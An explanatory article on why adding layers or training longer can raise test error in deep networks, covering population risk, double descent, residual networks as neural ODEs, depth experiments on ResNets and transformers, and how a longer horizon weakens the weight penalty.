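# Depth, training time and generalisation in deep networks: why more layers or longer training can raise error on unseen inputs

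## What depth, horizon and generalisation mean

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. It passes an input, such as the pixels of a photograph, through a sequence of layers, each of which transforms the output of the layer before it, and returns an answer, such as the label "cat". The number of layers is the network's depth, written L. Training adjusts the weights, usually in many thousands of small steps, to bring the network's answers on a collection of examples closer to the correct ones.

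Adding layers or training for longer usually lets a network fit its training examples more closely. Both often improve its answers on new inputs too, but sometimes they make those answers worse even while the fit to the training examples keeps improving. Explaining when this happens requires some definitions, because people often use "accuracy" for different quantities that can move in opposite directions.

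### Risk, training error and the gap

A predictor is a fixed function F, such as a trained network, that turns an input x into a prediction F(x). A loss function ℓ(F(x), y) scores the prediction against the correct answer y, and a higher score is worse. In classification, the simplest loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. When the answer is a number, the usual loss is the squared difference between F(x) and y.

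Suppose that pairs of inputs and answers arise from some probability distribution P. The population risk of F is its expected loss on a fresh pair from P:

R(F) = E[ℓ(F(x), y)]

The training error, or empirical risk, is the average loss over the n examples that the network trained on:

R̂(F) = (1/n) · [ℓ(F(x₁), y₁) + … + ℓ(F(xₙ), yₙ)]

The generalisation gap is population risk minus training error, R(F) − R̂(F), as in *Understanding Generalization from Embedding Dimension and Distributional Convergence* (2026). A lookup table that stores every training example and guesses randomly on all other inputs has zero training error but the population risk of random guessing, so its gap equals its risk.

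We can't calculate R(F) because we don't know P, so we estimate it by setting some examples aside before training and measuring the average loss on them afterwards. *Generalization*, a chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, explains why this works. F was chosen without using the held-out examples, so the average loss on them is an ordinary sample mean and an unbiased estimate of R(F). The training error tends to underestimate R(F) because the weights depend on the same examples used to compute it.

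If a network makes 0 errors on 1,000 training cases and 80 errors on 1,000 held-out test cases, its training error is 0%, its test error is 8%, and the estimated gap is 8 percentage points. The network gets each test case wrong independently with probability ε, the true risk, so the result for each case has variance ε(1 − ε). Using 8% as the estimate of ε, the standard error of the test error is √(0.08 × 0.92 / 1,000), or about 0.9 points. The true risk plausibly lies between 6.3% and 9.7%.

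Sampling error matters when comparing networks of different depths. If a shallower network made 80 errors on 1,000 test cases and a deeper one made 70 on a separate set of 1,000, the improvement would be 1 percentage point with a standard error of about 1.2, so it could easily be due to chance. Testing both networks on the same cases helps, because they then face the same hard ones. Dive into Deep Learning's *Generalization in Classification* gives 10,000 as the number of test cases needed for a 95% margin of one point, assuming the worst case of a 50% error rate. At an error rate of 8%, the same calculation gives about 3,000.

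The standard error reflects chance in the choice of test examples but not in training, where two runs of the same recipe with different random starting weights give different networks. Papers do not always make clear which kind of variation their error bars show, a complaint made in lecture notes from the University of Edinburgh. Test results also become less reliable when the same test set is used to choose between networks. If someone trains networks at twenty depths and reports the lowest of the twenty test errors, that result is partly due to luck. Careful experimenters therefore choose the depth on a separate validation set and use the test set only once.

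### Unseen inputs and shifted inputs

An unseen input is absent from the training set but comes from the same distribution P. A shifted input comes from a different distribution or lies outside the range of the training data, and predicting on it is extrapolation. Raschka, in *Machine Learning Q and AI*, gives the example of a spam filter that starts to receive much longer emails from senders in another time zone. This is covariate shift, in which the inputs change but the relation between input and answer (here, what makes an email spam) does not.

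Statements about generalisation usually cover only unseen inputs from the same distribution as the training data, and the formulas above assume this by using the same P for both. Dive into Deep Learning states that if the distribution changes, nothing follows about generalisation without a further assumption about how it changed. An 8% test error on photographs from one hospital's scanner therefore estimates the error on more photographs from that scanner, and it may be far off for another machine.

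In practice, it is easy to let training data leak into the test set. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) points out that a row of data is not always an independent unit. If ten scans of one patient are split between the training and test sets, the test scans are not really unseen, and the test error will underestimate the network's error on new patients.

### Overfitting, interpolation and double descent

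Overfitting here means that training error falls, or stays near zero, while population risk rises. *Overfitting has a limitation* (2025) and Princeton University's *Basics of generalization theory* use the word more loosely, for a large gap between training error and error on unseen inputs. Suppose that a shallow network has 5% training error and 10% test error, and a deeper one has 0% and 8%. Judged by the gap alone, the deeper network looks worse, because its gap is 8 points rather than 5, but it has the lower test error.

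The classical explanation of overfitting is the bias-variance trade-off. Let the answers be y = g(x) + noise, where g is the true relation and the noise has mean zero and variance σ². Now imagine training the same kind of model on many different random training sets. At a given x, the expected squared error splits into three parts, in the form that Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, gives:

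expected squared error = (average prediction − g(x))² + variance of the predictions + σ²

The squared term is the bias, the error that remains after averaging predictions over training sets because the model is too rigid to express g. The variance measures how much the prediction changes from one training set to another. A model with more capacity, meaning one that can fit a wider range of functions, has less bias and, on the classical account, more variance. On that account, test error follows a U-shaped curve, falling and then rising as capacity grows.

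*Deep Double Descent*, by Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues, gives the example of fitting polynomials to noisy points scattered around a cubic curve. A straight line misses the shape and a cubic fits well. As the degree rises further, the fit to the underlying curve gets worse, until the polynomial has just enough freedom to pass through every noisy point and swings wildly between them.

Interpolation means fitting every training example exactly, noise included. The interpolation threshold is the capacity at which this first becomes possible. *Understanding the double descent curve in Machine Learning* (2022) places it, in theory, where the number of parameters exceeds the number of examples times the number of classes, which is 500,000 parameters for 50,000 images in ten classes. That count is only a guide, since Nakkiran and colleagues moved the threshold in their experiments by changing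 the optimiser, the number of examples or the share of wrong labels.

In linear regression, one can calculate how bad the threshold can be. Zhao gives the result for p parameters and n examples, both large, with uncorrelated features of equal variance. Below the threshold, the part of the risk due to noise is σ²γ/(1 − γ), where γ = p/n. This is σ² with half as many parameters as examples and 9σ² with nine tenths as many, and it grows without limit as γ approaches 1. Beyond the threshold, many solutions fit the data perfectly. If the procedure picks the one with the smallest weights, the noise part becomes σ²/(γ − 1), which shrinks as γ grows and is back to σ² at twice as many parameters as examples. But a second part of the risk, r²(1 − 1/γ), where r² is the squared size of the true coefficients, grows towards r², so an enormous linear model does no better than always predicting zero.

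Double descent is a pattern in which test error falls as models grow, rises to a peak at the interpolation threshold, where a model is only just large enough to fit the training set, and then falls again. Mikhail Belkin and colleagues named it in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (2018), and Nakkiran and colleagues then found it in modern networks for image recognition and translation. One of their examples is ResNet18, a standard image network, trained on the CIFAR-10 photographs with 15% label noise. Without added noise the peak is much smaller and easy to miss. Nakkiran and colleagues explain that a model at the threshold has effectively only one way to fit the training data, and fitting the wrong labels makes its predictions worse on all inputs. A larger model can fit the data perfectly in many ways, and gradient descent tends to find a good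 one, for reasons they could not give. According to *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026), a full theory for deep networks was still missing in 2026. Test error can also rise and fall a second time as training continues. Double descent does not mean that larger models are always better, and the ResNet18 experiment widened the layers at constant depth, so the effect of adding layers needs separate evidence.

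### The residual block as a time step

Most very deep networks are residual networks, or ResNets, which Kaiming He and colleagues introduced in 2015. In an ordinary network each layer replaces its input with something new. In a ResNet each block keeps its input and adds a correction:

x(k+1) = x(k) + Δt · f(x(k), u(k))

Here x(k) is the state, the list of numbers that represents the input after k blocks. The weights of block k are u(k), and f is the correction they produce, for instance a matrix multiplication followed by a simple nonlinear function. Δt is a positive number that scales the correction. The original ResNet has Δt = 1, so its formula omits Δt.

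The reason for writing Δt is that the formula is then Euler's method, the oldest recipe for solving a differential equation by computer: from the current point, move a short step in the direction the equation gives, and repeat. The equation in question is

dx/dt = f(x(t), u(t)), for t from 0 to T

and it goes by the name of a neural ODE (ordinary differential equation). T is the horizon, the length of time over which the equation runs. L blocks of step Δt cover a horizon of

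T = L · Δt

so depth and horizon are proportional as long as the step stays the same. In one example in *Sparsity in long-time control of neural ODEs* (2021), a time of 1.5 corresponds to 7 layers, or roughly 0.2 per layer. Papers that work directly with the blocks often set Δt = 1 and count the horizon in blocks, as Püttschneider, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Towards an Optimal Control Foundation of Early Exits*, do.

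Püttschneider and colleagues also recall that in a ResNet with constant state size, a block whose weights are all zero passes its input on unchanged. A deeper ResNet can therefore always copy a shallower one by setting the weights of its surplus blocks to zero, so the lowest training error it can reach is no higher than the shallower network's. This makes the harm from depth look puzzling, but it doesn't guarantee that the weights with the lowest training error, or the weights that training actually finds, will predict well on unseen inputs.

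### Finer steps or a longer horizon

Since T = L · Δt, one can add layers either by keeping T fixed and taking smaller steps, or by keeping Δt fixed and increasing T. A toy network illustrates the difference. Its state is a single number that starts at 1, f(x, u) = u·x, and u = 1 in every block.

| Blocks L | Step Δt | Horizon T | Final state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 1 | 2.59 |
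| 100 | 0.01 | 1 | 2.70 |
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 1,024 |

With T = 1, the output approaches 2.72, the exact solution of the differential equation. Adding layers beyond the first few dozen blocks hardly changes it. Ten full-size blocks give a very different output.

Training would choose the weights separately for each network. If the ten full-size blocks use u = 0.1, their final state is 2.59, the same as that of the ten fine steps. Both networks can reach the same function, but they need weights of different sizes. Training objectives commonly include a penalty on squared weights, which for a neural ODE is summed over time as Δt · u². This penalty is 1.0 for the fine-step network and 0.1 for the long-horizon network. *Large-Time Asymptotics in Deep Learning* (Esteve-Yagüe, Geshkovski and colleagues, 2021) proves more generally that, for neural ODEs in which scaling the weights scales f by the same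 factor, stretching a solution over a horizon T times as long and dividing the weights by T gives the same final state. Lengthening the horizon therefore changes the trade-off between a close fit and small weights, and so may change the predictor that training produces.

Esteve-Yagüe and colleagues cite a 2018 theorem by Matthew Thorpe and Yves van Gennip that, with T held at 1, the optimal weights of the layered network converge to those of the neural ODE as the steps shrink. Test error should then level off with depth, at least if training comes close to the optimum, which the theorem does not guarantee. Lengthening the horizon leads to a different limit. Esteve-Yagüe and colleagues prove that, if the network can fit the training set exactly and the loss can reach zero, then as T grows at a fixed weight penalty the optimal weights, rescaled to a horizon of 1, approach the smallest weights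 that fit every training example, noise included. The contrast also matters for bounds on the generalisation gap. *Why and When Deep is Better than Shallow* (Sonoda, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2025) gives a bound in which the statistical penalty for extra layers depends on how many distinguishable functions they add.

An ordinary ResNet has no explicit Δt. Its step size depends on the trained weights, so adding blocks can make the steps finer, lengthen the horizon, or do both. *Multi-level Residual Networks from Dynamical Systems View* (2017) calls this the implicit step size and assumes a fixed horizon, which implies that the corrections should shrink in inverse proportion to the number of blocks. In its measurements on a ResNet with 15 blocks, most blocks make a correction that is small relative to the state it modifies. This is consistent with a fixed horizon, but measurements at one depth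 do not establish how the corrections scale with depth. If doubling the number of blocks shrinks the corrections by less than half, the network takes finer steps and also has a longer horizon.

### Horizon and training time

The variable t in a neural ODE marks how far an input has travelled through the layers. It is unrelated to training time, which is the number of gradient steps, or of passes over the data, used to set the weights. Suppose a network of 50 blocks is trained for 100,000 gradient steps. Each step sends a batch of examples through all 50 blocks. After training, a new photograph still goes through 50 blocks, with no gradient steps. Doubling the number of blocks at a fixed Δt doubles both the horizon and the compute needed for each prediction, while doubling the training time changes only the weights.

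In the titles by Esteve-Yagüe and colleagues and in the work on sparsity, "large-time" and "long-time" refer to the horizon, which is easy to confuse with training time. A theorem about what happens as time goes to infinity therefore concerns ever deeper networks with optimal weights, not a network of fixed depth that trains for too long.

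## What happens to test error when networks are made deeper

Population risk is training error plus the generalisation gap, so extra layers can raise it in two ways. They may increase training error, or they may widen the gap by more than any reduction in training error. Experiments show three patterns, which can be distinguished by their training error.

| Pattern | Training error with more layers | Test error with more layers |
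|---|---|---|
| Failure to train | rises | rises |
| Overfitting with a closer fit | falls | rises |
| A worse perfect fit | stays near zero | rises |

Making a network deeper can raise test error in three ways. The first is a failure to train, in which better weights exist but the training procedure does not find them. The second is classical overfitting, in which the deeper network fits the training examples more closely but does worse on unseen ones. The third is a worse perfect fit, which can arise when the shallower network already fits every training example, so that extra layers can only change which of the many perfect fits training finds. Each calls for a different remedy, and test error alone does not show which one occurred.

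### Plain networks that fail to train

The best-known failure to train comes from *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015), the paper that introduced residual networks. It includes experiments on "plain" networks, which lack the shortcut that adds a block's input to its output. On CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training and 10,000 test photographs in ten classes, a 56-layer plain network had a higher error than a 20-layer one on both the training and test images. At 110 layers the error exceeded 60%. The same thing happened on ImageNet, a set of 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, where the validation error rose from 27.94% at 18 plain layers to 28.54% at 34.

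Overfitting cannot explain the higher error of the deeper plain networks, because it would have lowered their training error. These networks had enough capacity to match the shallower ones, since a deeper plain network can copy a shallower one, but training did not find weights that did as well.

Kaiming He and colleagues thought vanishing gradients were unlikely to explain the higher error of their deeper networks. Training adjusts each weight according to its gradient, the rate at which the loss changes as that weight changes. The computer finds the gradient for an early layer by working backwards from the output, multiplying by one factor per layer. If the typical factor is 0.9, the gradient shrinks to about 0.5% of its size over 50 layers, and the earliest layers hardly learn. The researchers used batch normalisation, which rescales each layer's outputs to a standard mean and spread,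 and they checked that the gradients kept healthy sizes. Training for three times as long did not help. They conjectured that deep plain networks converge extremely slowly, and left the reason open.

Adding the shortcuts reversed the ranking, and ImageNet error fell from 27.88% with 18 layers to 25.03% with 34 and 21.43% with 152. A follow-up paper, *Identity Mappings in Deep Residual Networks* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2016), shows why gradients travel well through residual networks. If each block only adds a correction to its input, the final state is the state at any earlier block plus the sum of all later corrections. The gradient at that earlier block is then the gradient at the output multiplied by 1 plus a term that depends on the weights. Because of the 1, part of the gradient reaches the earlier block undiminished, however many blocks lie between.

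"Identity Mappings in Deep Residual Networks" reports an experiment that weakened the shortcuts in a 110-layer network with 54 blocks. Halving the shortcut in every block shrinks the gradient transmitted directly through the shortcuts by a factor of 2⁵⁴, and training failed. When the correction each block adds was halved as well, the network trained, but its test error was 12.35%, compared with 6.61% with unweakened shortcuts. Its training error was also higher.

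### A thousand residual layers

Shortcuts did not make depth harmless. The 2015 paper also includes residual networks of very different depths on CIFAR-10:

| Layers | Parameters | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.27 million | 8.75% |
| 56 | 0.85 million | 6.97% |
| 110 | 1.7 million | 6.43% |
| 1,202 | 19.4 million | 7.93% |

The 110-layer figure is the best of five runs, which averaged 6.61%. The 1,202-layer network is 1.3 points worse than that average. The standard error of such a difference on 10,000 test images is about 0.4 points, so an unlucky test set is unlikely to explain the gap. The 1,202-layer network trained without difficulty and misclassified fewer than 0.1% of its training images. He and colleagues attributed its worse test error to overfitting, since 19.4 million parameters may be more than 50,000 small images require. However, they also reported a similar training error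 for the 110-layer network, so the deeper network seems to have done worse on test images without fitting the training images more closely, as it would in ordinary overfitting.

The 2016 paper complicates the overfitting explanation. In the original block, the sum of input and correction passes through a ReLU, a function that sets negative numbers to zero. The shortcut is therefore not quite clean, and over hundreds of blocks the truncation adds up. He and colleagues moved the normalisation and the ReLU to the start of the correction branch, so that nothing touches the sum. They compared the two designs on CIFAR-10 and reported the median of five runs:

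| Layers | Original blocks | Reordered blocks |
|---|---|---|
| 110 | 6.61% | 6.37% |
| 164 | 5.93% | 5.46% |
| 1,001 | 7.61% | 4.92% |

Going from 164 to 1,001 layers raised the test error by 1.7 points with the original blocks but lowered it by half a point with the reordered blocks. The pattern was the same on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. The error rose from 25.16% to 27.82% with the original blocks and fell from 24.33% to 22.71% with the reordered ones.

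The 1,001-layer networks had 10.2 million parameters and learned from the same 50,000 images, but the reordered network did better than the original. Having more parameters than training examples therefore can't be enough to make a very deep network worse. The original design seems to do worse partly because it trains poorly. Its training loss fell very slowly at first, whereas the reordered 1,001-layer network reached the lowest training loss of all the networks in the study. *Improved Residual Networks for Image and Video Recognition* (2020) confirms that the original design ends with a worse training loss at 1,001 layers than at 164, and that it does not start to converge at 2,000 or 3,002 layers. The original 1,001-layer network could still make very few mistakes on the training images, because the loss also depends on how confident the network is in its correct answers.

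Easier training does not fully explain the lower test error. At 164 layers, the reordered network finished with a slightly higher training loss than the original but still had a lower test error. He et al. attribute this to batch normalisation, which in the new order applies to the input of every weight layer and seems to act as a regulariser, discouraging overfitting. The 1,202-layer network also used a different kind of block from the 1,001-layer networks, so its result could still be due to overfitting.

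The same paper reports a clearer case of overfitting on ImageNet. A 200-layer network of the original design had a lower training error than a 152-layer one but a higher validation error, 21.8% against 21.3%. The difference is only about two standard errors on 50,000 validation images. With reordered blocks, the 200-layer network had the lower validation error, 20.7% against 21.1%.

Smaller differences in test error between deep networks are less reliable. *Learning Strict Identity Mappings in Deep Residual Networks* (2018) reports CIFAR-10 errors of 5.66% at 200 layers and 5.96% at 254 for networks with reordered blocks. The test set has 10,000 images, so the standard error of that difference is about as large as the difference itself.

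### Deeper networks that all fit perfectly

Comparing only networks that fit their training data completely rules out failure to train as an explanation for higher test error. Nichani, Radhakrishnan and Uhler (2021), in *Increasing Depth Leads to U-Shaped Test Risk in Over-parameterized Convolutional Networks*, made this comparison with residual networks trained on a random half of CIFAR-10 (25,000 images). They varied the depth from 10 to 100 layers and the width, meaning the number of channels (separate feature maps) in the first stage, between 16, 32 and 64. They trained each configuration with three random seeds for 500 passes over the data, and every network reached near-zero training loss.

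At each width, the test loss fell with depth up to a point and then rose. The networks trained without difficulty, so the deeper ones still fit the training data perfectly but did worse on unseen data. Nichani and colleagues found the same rise with a tenth of CIFAR-10 (500 images per class), though they ran that experiment only once.

Networks of width 8 were an exception, as their test loss levelled off with depth and did not clearly rise. They had not reached zero training loss even at large depths, so extra layers were still improving the fit. This supports the idea that extra depth does harm only after a network can interpolate its training data.

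Nichani and colleagues attribute the rise in test error to the capacity of the deep models. In support, they report that enlarging the filters, the small windows through which each layer processes the image, also raised the test loss. But their own results on width count against capacity as a general explanation. Widening the same interpolating networks also adds capacity, yet it lowered the test error, as in the double descent experiments of the previous section. Depth must therefore do something more specific than let the network fit more functions. Their theory, which concerns infinitely wide networks, suggests that depth changes how the network combines neighbouring pixels.

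The position of the extra layers also mattered. These networks have four stages, each with a lower resolution and more channels than the one before, and most of the blocks added in the main sweep went into the third. When Nichani and colleagues compared adding blocks to the first stage with adding them to the third, the networks with a longer third stage did worse. They suggest that a block adds more effective depth when it comes after the resolution has dropped.

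The turning point in these curves is not a general limit on depth, because the reordered networks of He and colleagues were still improving at 1,001 layers, ten times the greatest depth in this sweep. Those networks were trained on the full CIFAR-10 training set and used a different block and loss function.

### Depth or width on ImageNet

In larger-scale image recognition, added depth usually helps less and less. Tan and Le (2019), in *EfficientNet*, took one baseline network and increased its depth, its width and the resolution of its input images one at a time. Each change raised ImageNet accuracy, but the gains shrank once accuracy reached around 80%. They also note that a 1,000-layer ResNet is about as accurate as a 101-layer one.

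Their remedy was to grow depth, width and resolution together, multiplying them by 1.2, 1.1 and 1.15 respectively at each step. Compute grows in proportion to depth and to the squares of width and resolution, so each step multiplies it by 1.2 × 1.1² × 1.15² ≈ 1.9. Scaling up this way raised accuracy from 77.1% for the smallest network to 84.3% for the largest. Nichani and colleagues say that this does not contradict their U-shaped curve, because the EfficientNets did not reach near-zero training loss.

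In *Revisiting ResNets*, Bello, Fedus and colleagues (2021) seem to reach the opposite conclusion to Nichani and colleagues. They recommend scaling depth when overfitting is a risk, and width otherwise. They trained ResNets of 101 to 400 layers, at up to twice the standard width and at four image resolutions, for 10, 100 or 350 passes over ImageNet, and compared accuracy at equal speed. With 10 passes, wider networks were more accurate than deeper ones. With 100, the result depended on the resolution. With 350, deeper networks were much more accurate at every resolution, and widening sometimes lowered accuracy even with stronger regularisation.

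Their proposed explanation is the number of parameters. Doubling the width of a layer quadruples its weights, while doubling the number of layers roughly doubles the network's total. Layers added early in the network add even fewer weights because there are few channels there.

Nichani and colleagues tested whether adding layers at a fixed width raises test error. Bello and colleagues compared adding depth with adding width for the same increase in running time, so depth could do better even if it raised test error, as long as width raised it more. They also used about fifty times as many images and increased the regularisation with network size to keep the larger networks from overfitting. Under those conditions, networks with up to 400 layers were still worthwhile. Neither group varied depth on ImageNet while training every network to fit the training data perfectly, an experiment that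 would connect their results.

### Language models that get worse with depth

Modern language models are transformers. They predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, and their residual blocks alternate between mixing information across tokens and processing each token separately. Their loss, measured in nats, is the average negative logarithm of the probability they gave to the token that came next. A loss 0.1 nats higher means the typical probability given to the right token is about 10% lower.

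Developers often train language models on a single pass through a huge collection of text. Each batch is then new to the model, so the training loss estimates the loss on unseen text, and there is almost no generalisation gap. If extra layers raise the loss of such a model, the cause is poor optimisation rather than overfitting.

Fahim and Karim (2026) argue in *The Depth Delusion* that this happens early and that large models are far too deep. They trained 30 transformers with 2 to 80 layers and up to about 7 billion parameters on SlimPajama, a collection of text from the web and other sources. At a width of 512 (the length of each token's state vector), the loss fell from 3.945 with 2 layers to 3.435 with 16, then rose to 3.468 with 24, although the 24-layer model had 25% more parameters than the 16-layer one. With 32 layers, the loss was 3.441.

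This is thin evidence for a U-shaped curve. The loss rises by 0.033 nats from 16 to 24 layers, and most of that rise is gone at 32, whereas the penalty in Fahim and Karim's formula grows with every layer past the critical depth. Each architecture was trained once, with the same random seed, so we can't tell how much the loss would vary between runs, although Fahim and Karim state that fixing the seed makes the differences purely a matter of architecture. Their fitted scaling law also has a root-mean-square error of 0.113 nats on the measured losses, more than three times the rise from 16 to 24 layers.

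The larger models give stronger evidence. At about 1 billion parameters, the loss was lowest with 24 layers, at 2.821, and rose steadily to 2.978 with 80. At about 3 billion, it was lowest with 40 layers. At about 7 billion, a model with 32 layers and a width of 4,096 had a loss of 2.298, against 2.417 for one with 64 layers and a width of 2,816. That gap of 0.119 nats is too big to put down to ordinary variation between runs.

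However, the parameter counts for this comparison are inconsistent. In one place the 64-layer model has 6.38 billion parameters and the 32-layer model has 6.86 billion, and in another they have 7.08 billion and 6.92 billion. If the first pair is correct, the deeper model was 7% smaller, which would explain part of its higher loss. The deeper models were also narrower in all of the larger comparisons. These results show that giving up too much width for depth at a fixed size can raise loss, but they don't show that adding layers does so on its own.

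### Weak gradients or idle layers

Fahim and Karim do not blame overfitting. Their explanation is a version of the vanishing gradient, which they call gradient starvation. In a network of D layers, they propose, the gradient at layer ℓ is weaker than at the last layer by a factor of

exp(−(D − ℓ)/τ)

where τ, the persistence length, is the number of layers over which the gradient shrinks to 37% of its size. Wider networks have a longer τ. Once the depth exceeds τ, the earliest layers learn too slowly to be worth their cost, and the loss rises.

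Their measured gradients do weaken towards the early layers, but the predicted depth at which starvation sets in does not match the losses. They fit this depth as τ = 2.06 · W^0.44, where W is the width. At width 512, τ is about 32 layers, yet the loss was lowest at 16. At width 2,816, τ is about 68, so the 64-layer model that did worse in the 7-billion comparison should not yet have been starved. They took the measurements after 1,000 training steps, while the learning rate (the size of each weight adjustment) was still warming up, so the measurements are weak evidence about gradients later in training. Their mathematical argument starts from an upper limit on the gradient that grows with the number of layers, and such a limit cannot show that gradients shrink.

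Other work finds no such decay. *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) tests otherwise identical transformers of 12 to 32 layers and concludes that depth alone need not make gradients unstable. The problem is in the late layers, which come close to copying their input and contribute little.

Sun, Song and colleagues (2025) found in *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models* that the deep layers of the Llama, Mistral, DeepSeek and Qwen models are much less effective than expected. They attribute this to Pre-Layer Normalization, a common design in which each block rescales its input to a standard size before processing it. As a result, early in training all blocks add corrections of similar size to the network's state. The state grows as the corrections accumulate, so later corrections change it proportionally less. If the corrections were independent and all of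 size 1, the state would have a size of about 10 after 100 blocks, and the next block would change it by only a tenth.

A layer that does little wastes compute but need not raise the loss. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) compared 132 public base models in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* and found that deeper ones generally score better. Depth still predicted performance after they controlled for other measures of scale, although comparing finished models cannot fully separate the effect of depth from that of everything else their developers changed. In Llama 3.1 70B, they found that layers in the second half of the network contributed much less than those in the first half. Skipping one of the later layers had little effect on the computations after it but did affect the prediction for the current token. These layers seem to refine the current prediction rather than build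 on each other's results.

They also trained linear maps to predict the states of a deeper Qwen model from those of a shallower one. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, so layer 10 of 20 corresponds roughly to layer 20 of 40. The deeper model appears to spread the same computation over more, smaller steps. In the terms of the previous section, this looks like a finer step size over a fixed horizon, so one would expect extra layers to bring diminishing gains rather than harm.

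Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, studied Qwen-2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters and found that the share of layers that contribute effectively stays about the same as the models grow. The models did not use more of their layers on harder problems. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) reports that language-model loss falls in inverse proportion to depth, probably because many similar layers average out one another's errors. Under this relationship, going from 32 to 64 layers reduces loss half as much as going from 16 to 32, and adding layers never raises it.

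How much a model uses its later layers also seems to depend on how it was trained. *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025) finds that models that gain layers during training use their later layers more than models trained at full depth from the start.

### When 512 layers help

In *LayerRoPE*, Srivastava and Kanan (2026) tested the limits of depth in language models by varying only the number of layers in a narrow transformer, from 48 to 512, which increased its size from 18 to 111 million parameters. They trained six designs on C4, a large collection of web text, with two random seeds for each depth up to 384 layers and one at 512.

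Four of the designs eventually got worse as layers were added. The one that normalises after each block failed to train from 192 layers onwards. Two others got worse beyond 96 layers. One of these scales down the input of later blocks, a correction Sun and colleagues had proposed for the curse of depth. The standard pre-normalised design improved up to 256 layers, then stalled, and was worse at 512. DeepNet, a design for very deep transformers, kept improving with depth but had a higher loss than the new method at every depth.

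A standard transformer learns a separate set of multipliers for every layer, applied after each normalisation. The new method, LayerRoPE, learns a shared set and adjusts it by a simple function of the layer's number, both where a block reads the state and where it writes to it. Training reduced the scale of what each block reads and increased the scale of what it writes. Loss fell almost without interruption as depth increased to 512 layers, and LayerRoPE's lead over the other designs grew with depth.

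Srivastava and Kanan also tuned the learning rate separately for each design at each depth. LayerRoPE still had the lowest loss at every depth, and the designs that had broken down or got worse by 192 layers still did, so the older designs did not simply need a different learning rate. All of these models were small, and each 512-layer result comes from a single run.

Even so, the sweep is hard to reconcile with a universal critical depth. Its parameter counts imply a width of about 128. The limit would then be about 12 layers under Fahim and Karim's rule of thumb, 2.43 times the natural logarithm of the width. The ordinary pre-normalised transformer, the same basic design they used, was still improving at twenty times that depth.

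## Why a longer horizon weakens the penalty on the weights

In experiments by Nichani and colleagues, networks with more layers still fit the training data perfectly but had higher error on unseen inputs. One possible explanation is that the extra layers weaken the penalty on the weights, since in some networks lengthening the horizon has exactly the same effect as lowering this penalty.

### Rescaling time

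Esteve-Yagüe and colleagues study a neural ODE, dx/dt = f(x, u), whose weights u(t) minimise

J(u) = E(x(T)) + λ · ∫₀ᵀ |u(t)|² dt

Here E(x(T)) is the training error, computed from the states the training examples reach at the end of the horizon. The integral is the weight penalty, and λ sets how much it counts.

The argument requires that multiplying all the weights by a positive number multiplies f by the same number. Mathematicians call such a function homogeneous of degree 1 in the weights. For example, doubling w and b doubles f(x, u) = w·σ(x) + b, where the matrix w and the vector b are trained and σ is a fixed nonlinear function.

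Now measure time as a fraction of the horizon. Let s run from 0 to 1 while t runs from 0 to T, so that t = Ts, and write z(s) = x(Ts) for the state at fraction s. By the chain rule,

dz/ds = T · f(z(s), u(Ts))

Because f is homogeneous, the factor T can move inside it. With new weights v(s) = T · u(Ts), the equation becomes

dz/ds = f(z(s), v(s)), for s from 0 to 1

This is a neural ODE with a horizon of 1. It ends in the same state as the original, since z(1) = x(T), so it has the same training error. Its weights are T times as large, and they act for 1/T of the time. The penalty changes as follows:

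∫₀ᵀ |u(t)|² dt = T · ∫₀¹ |u(Ts)|² ds = T · ∫₀¹ |v(s)|² / T² ds = (1/T) · ∫₀¹ |v(s)|² ds

The objective is therefore

J = E(z(1)) + (λ/T) · ∫₀¹ |v(s)|² ds

Each u on the long horizon corresponds to exactly one v on the short horizon, so the two problems have the same solutions up to rescaling. Training with T = 10 and λ = 0.01 gives the same predictor as training with T = 1 and λ = 0.001.

A longer horizon weakens the penalty because the penalty squares the weights. For the same reason, the penalty on the ten full-size blocks of the earlier toy network was only a tenth of the penalty on the ten fine steps.

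The same algebra works for a finite residual network. L full-size blocks with weights u(k) compute the same function as L blocks of step 1/L with weights L · u(k), and the penalty on the larger weights has the coefficient λ/L. If a 10-block and a 100-block network train with the same λ, the deeper one has a tenth of the effective penalty. It also takes finer steps, but the effect of finer steps fades as the number of blocks grows, while the effective penalty keeps falling.

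### Training error of at most C/T

The rescaling leads quickly to a bound on the training error. Suppose that some weights v on a horizon of 1 fit the training set exactly, and let S be the integral of their squares. Stretched over a horizon of T, they still fit exactly, and their penalty is λS/T. The optimal weights cannot have a higher objective than this. Since neither term of the objective can be negative, the training error of the optimal network is at most

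λS/T

which has the form C/T with a constant C that depends on the data and on λ. Lowering λ at a fixed horizon gives a matching bound proportional to λ.

S is larger when the data are harder to fit, and label noise makes them harder. Esteve-Yagüe and colleagues show that a neural ODE needs large weights to separate two inputs that start close together. If σ never stretches distances, the ratio of the final distance to the initial distance is at most the exponential of ∫|w| dt. For example, if two inputs start 0.01 apart and a wrong label on one requires their final states to be at least 1 apart, ∫|w| dt must be at least ln 100, or about 4.6. On a horizon of 1, the penalty integral must then be at least 4.6², or about 21. With λ = 0.1, fitting the wrong label adds at least 2.1 to the objective, which may be more than it reduces the training loss. The penalty needed at a horizon of 20 is a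 twentieth of that needed at a horizon of 1.

The rescaling also explains why the optimal weights approach the smallest exact fit as the horizon grows. Let v* be that fit on a horizon of 1. The optimal weights for any T, rescaled to a horizon of 1, are never larger than v*. If they were, v* stretched to horizon T would have a lower penalty and no training error, so the weights would not be optimal. As T grows, their training error goes to zero, so in the limit they fit exactly and are no larger than v*, which makes them a smallest exact fit too. Several fits may tie for smallest, so the proof establishes convergence only along a suitable sequence of horizons.

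This result assumes a loss that can reach zero, such as squared error. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, only approaches zero as the network becomes more confident. For that loss and one type of network, Esteve-Yagüe and colleagues prove that the training error falls almost as fast as 1/T, but they do not show which weights the network approaches.

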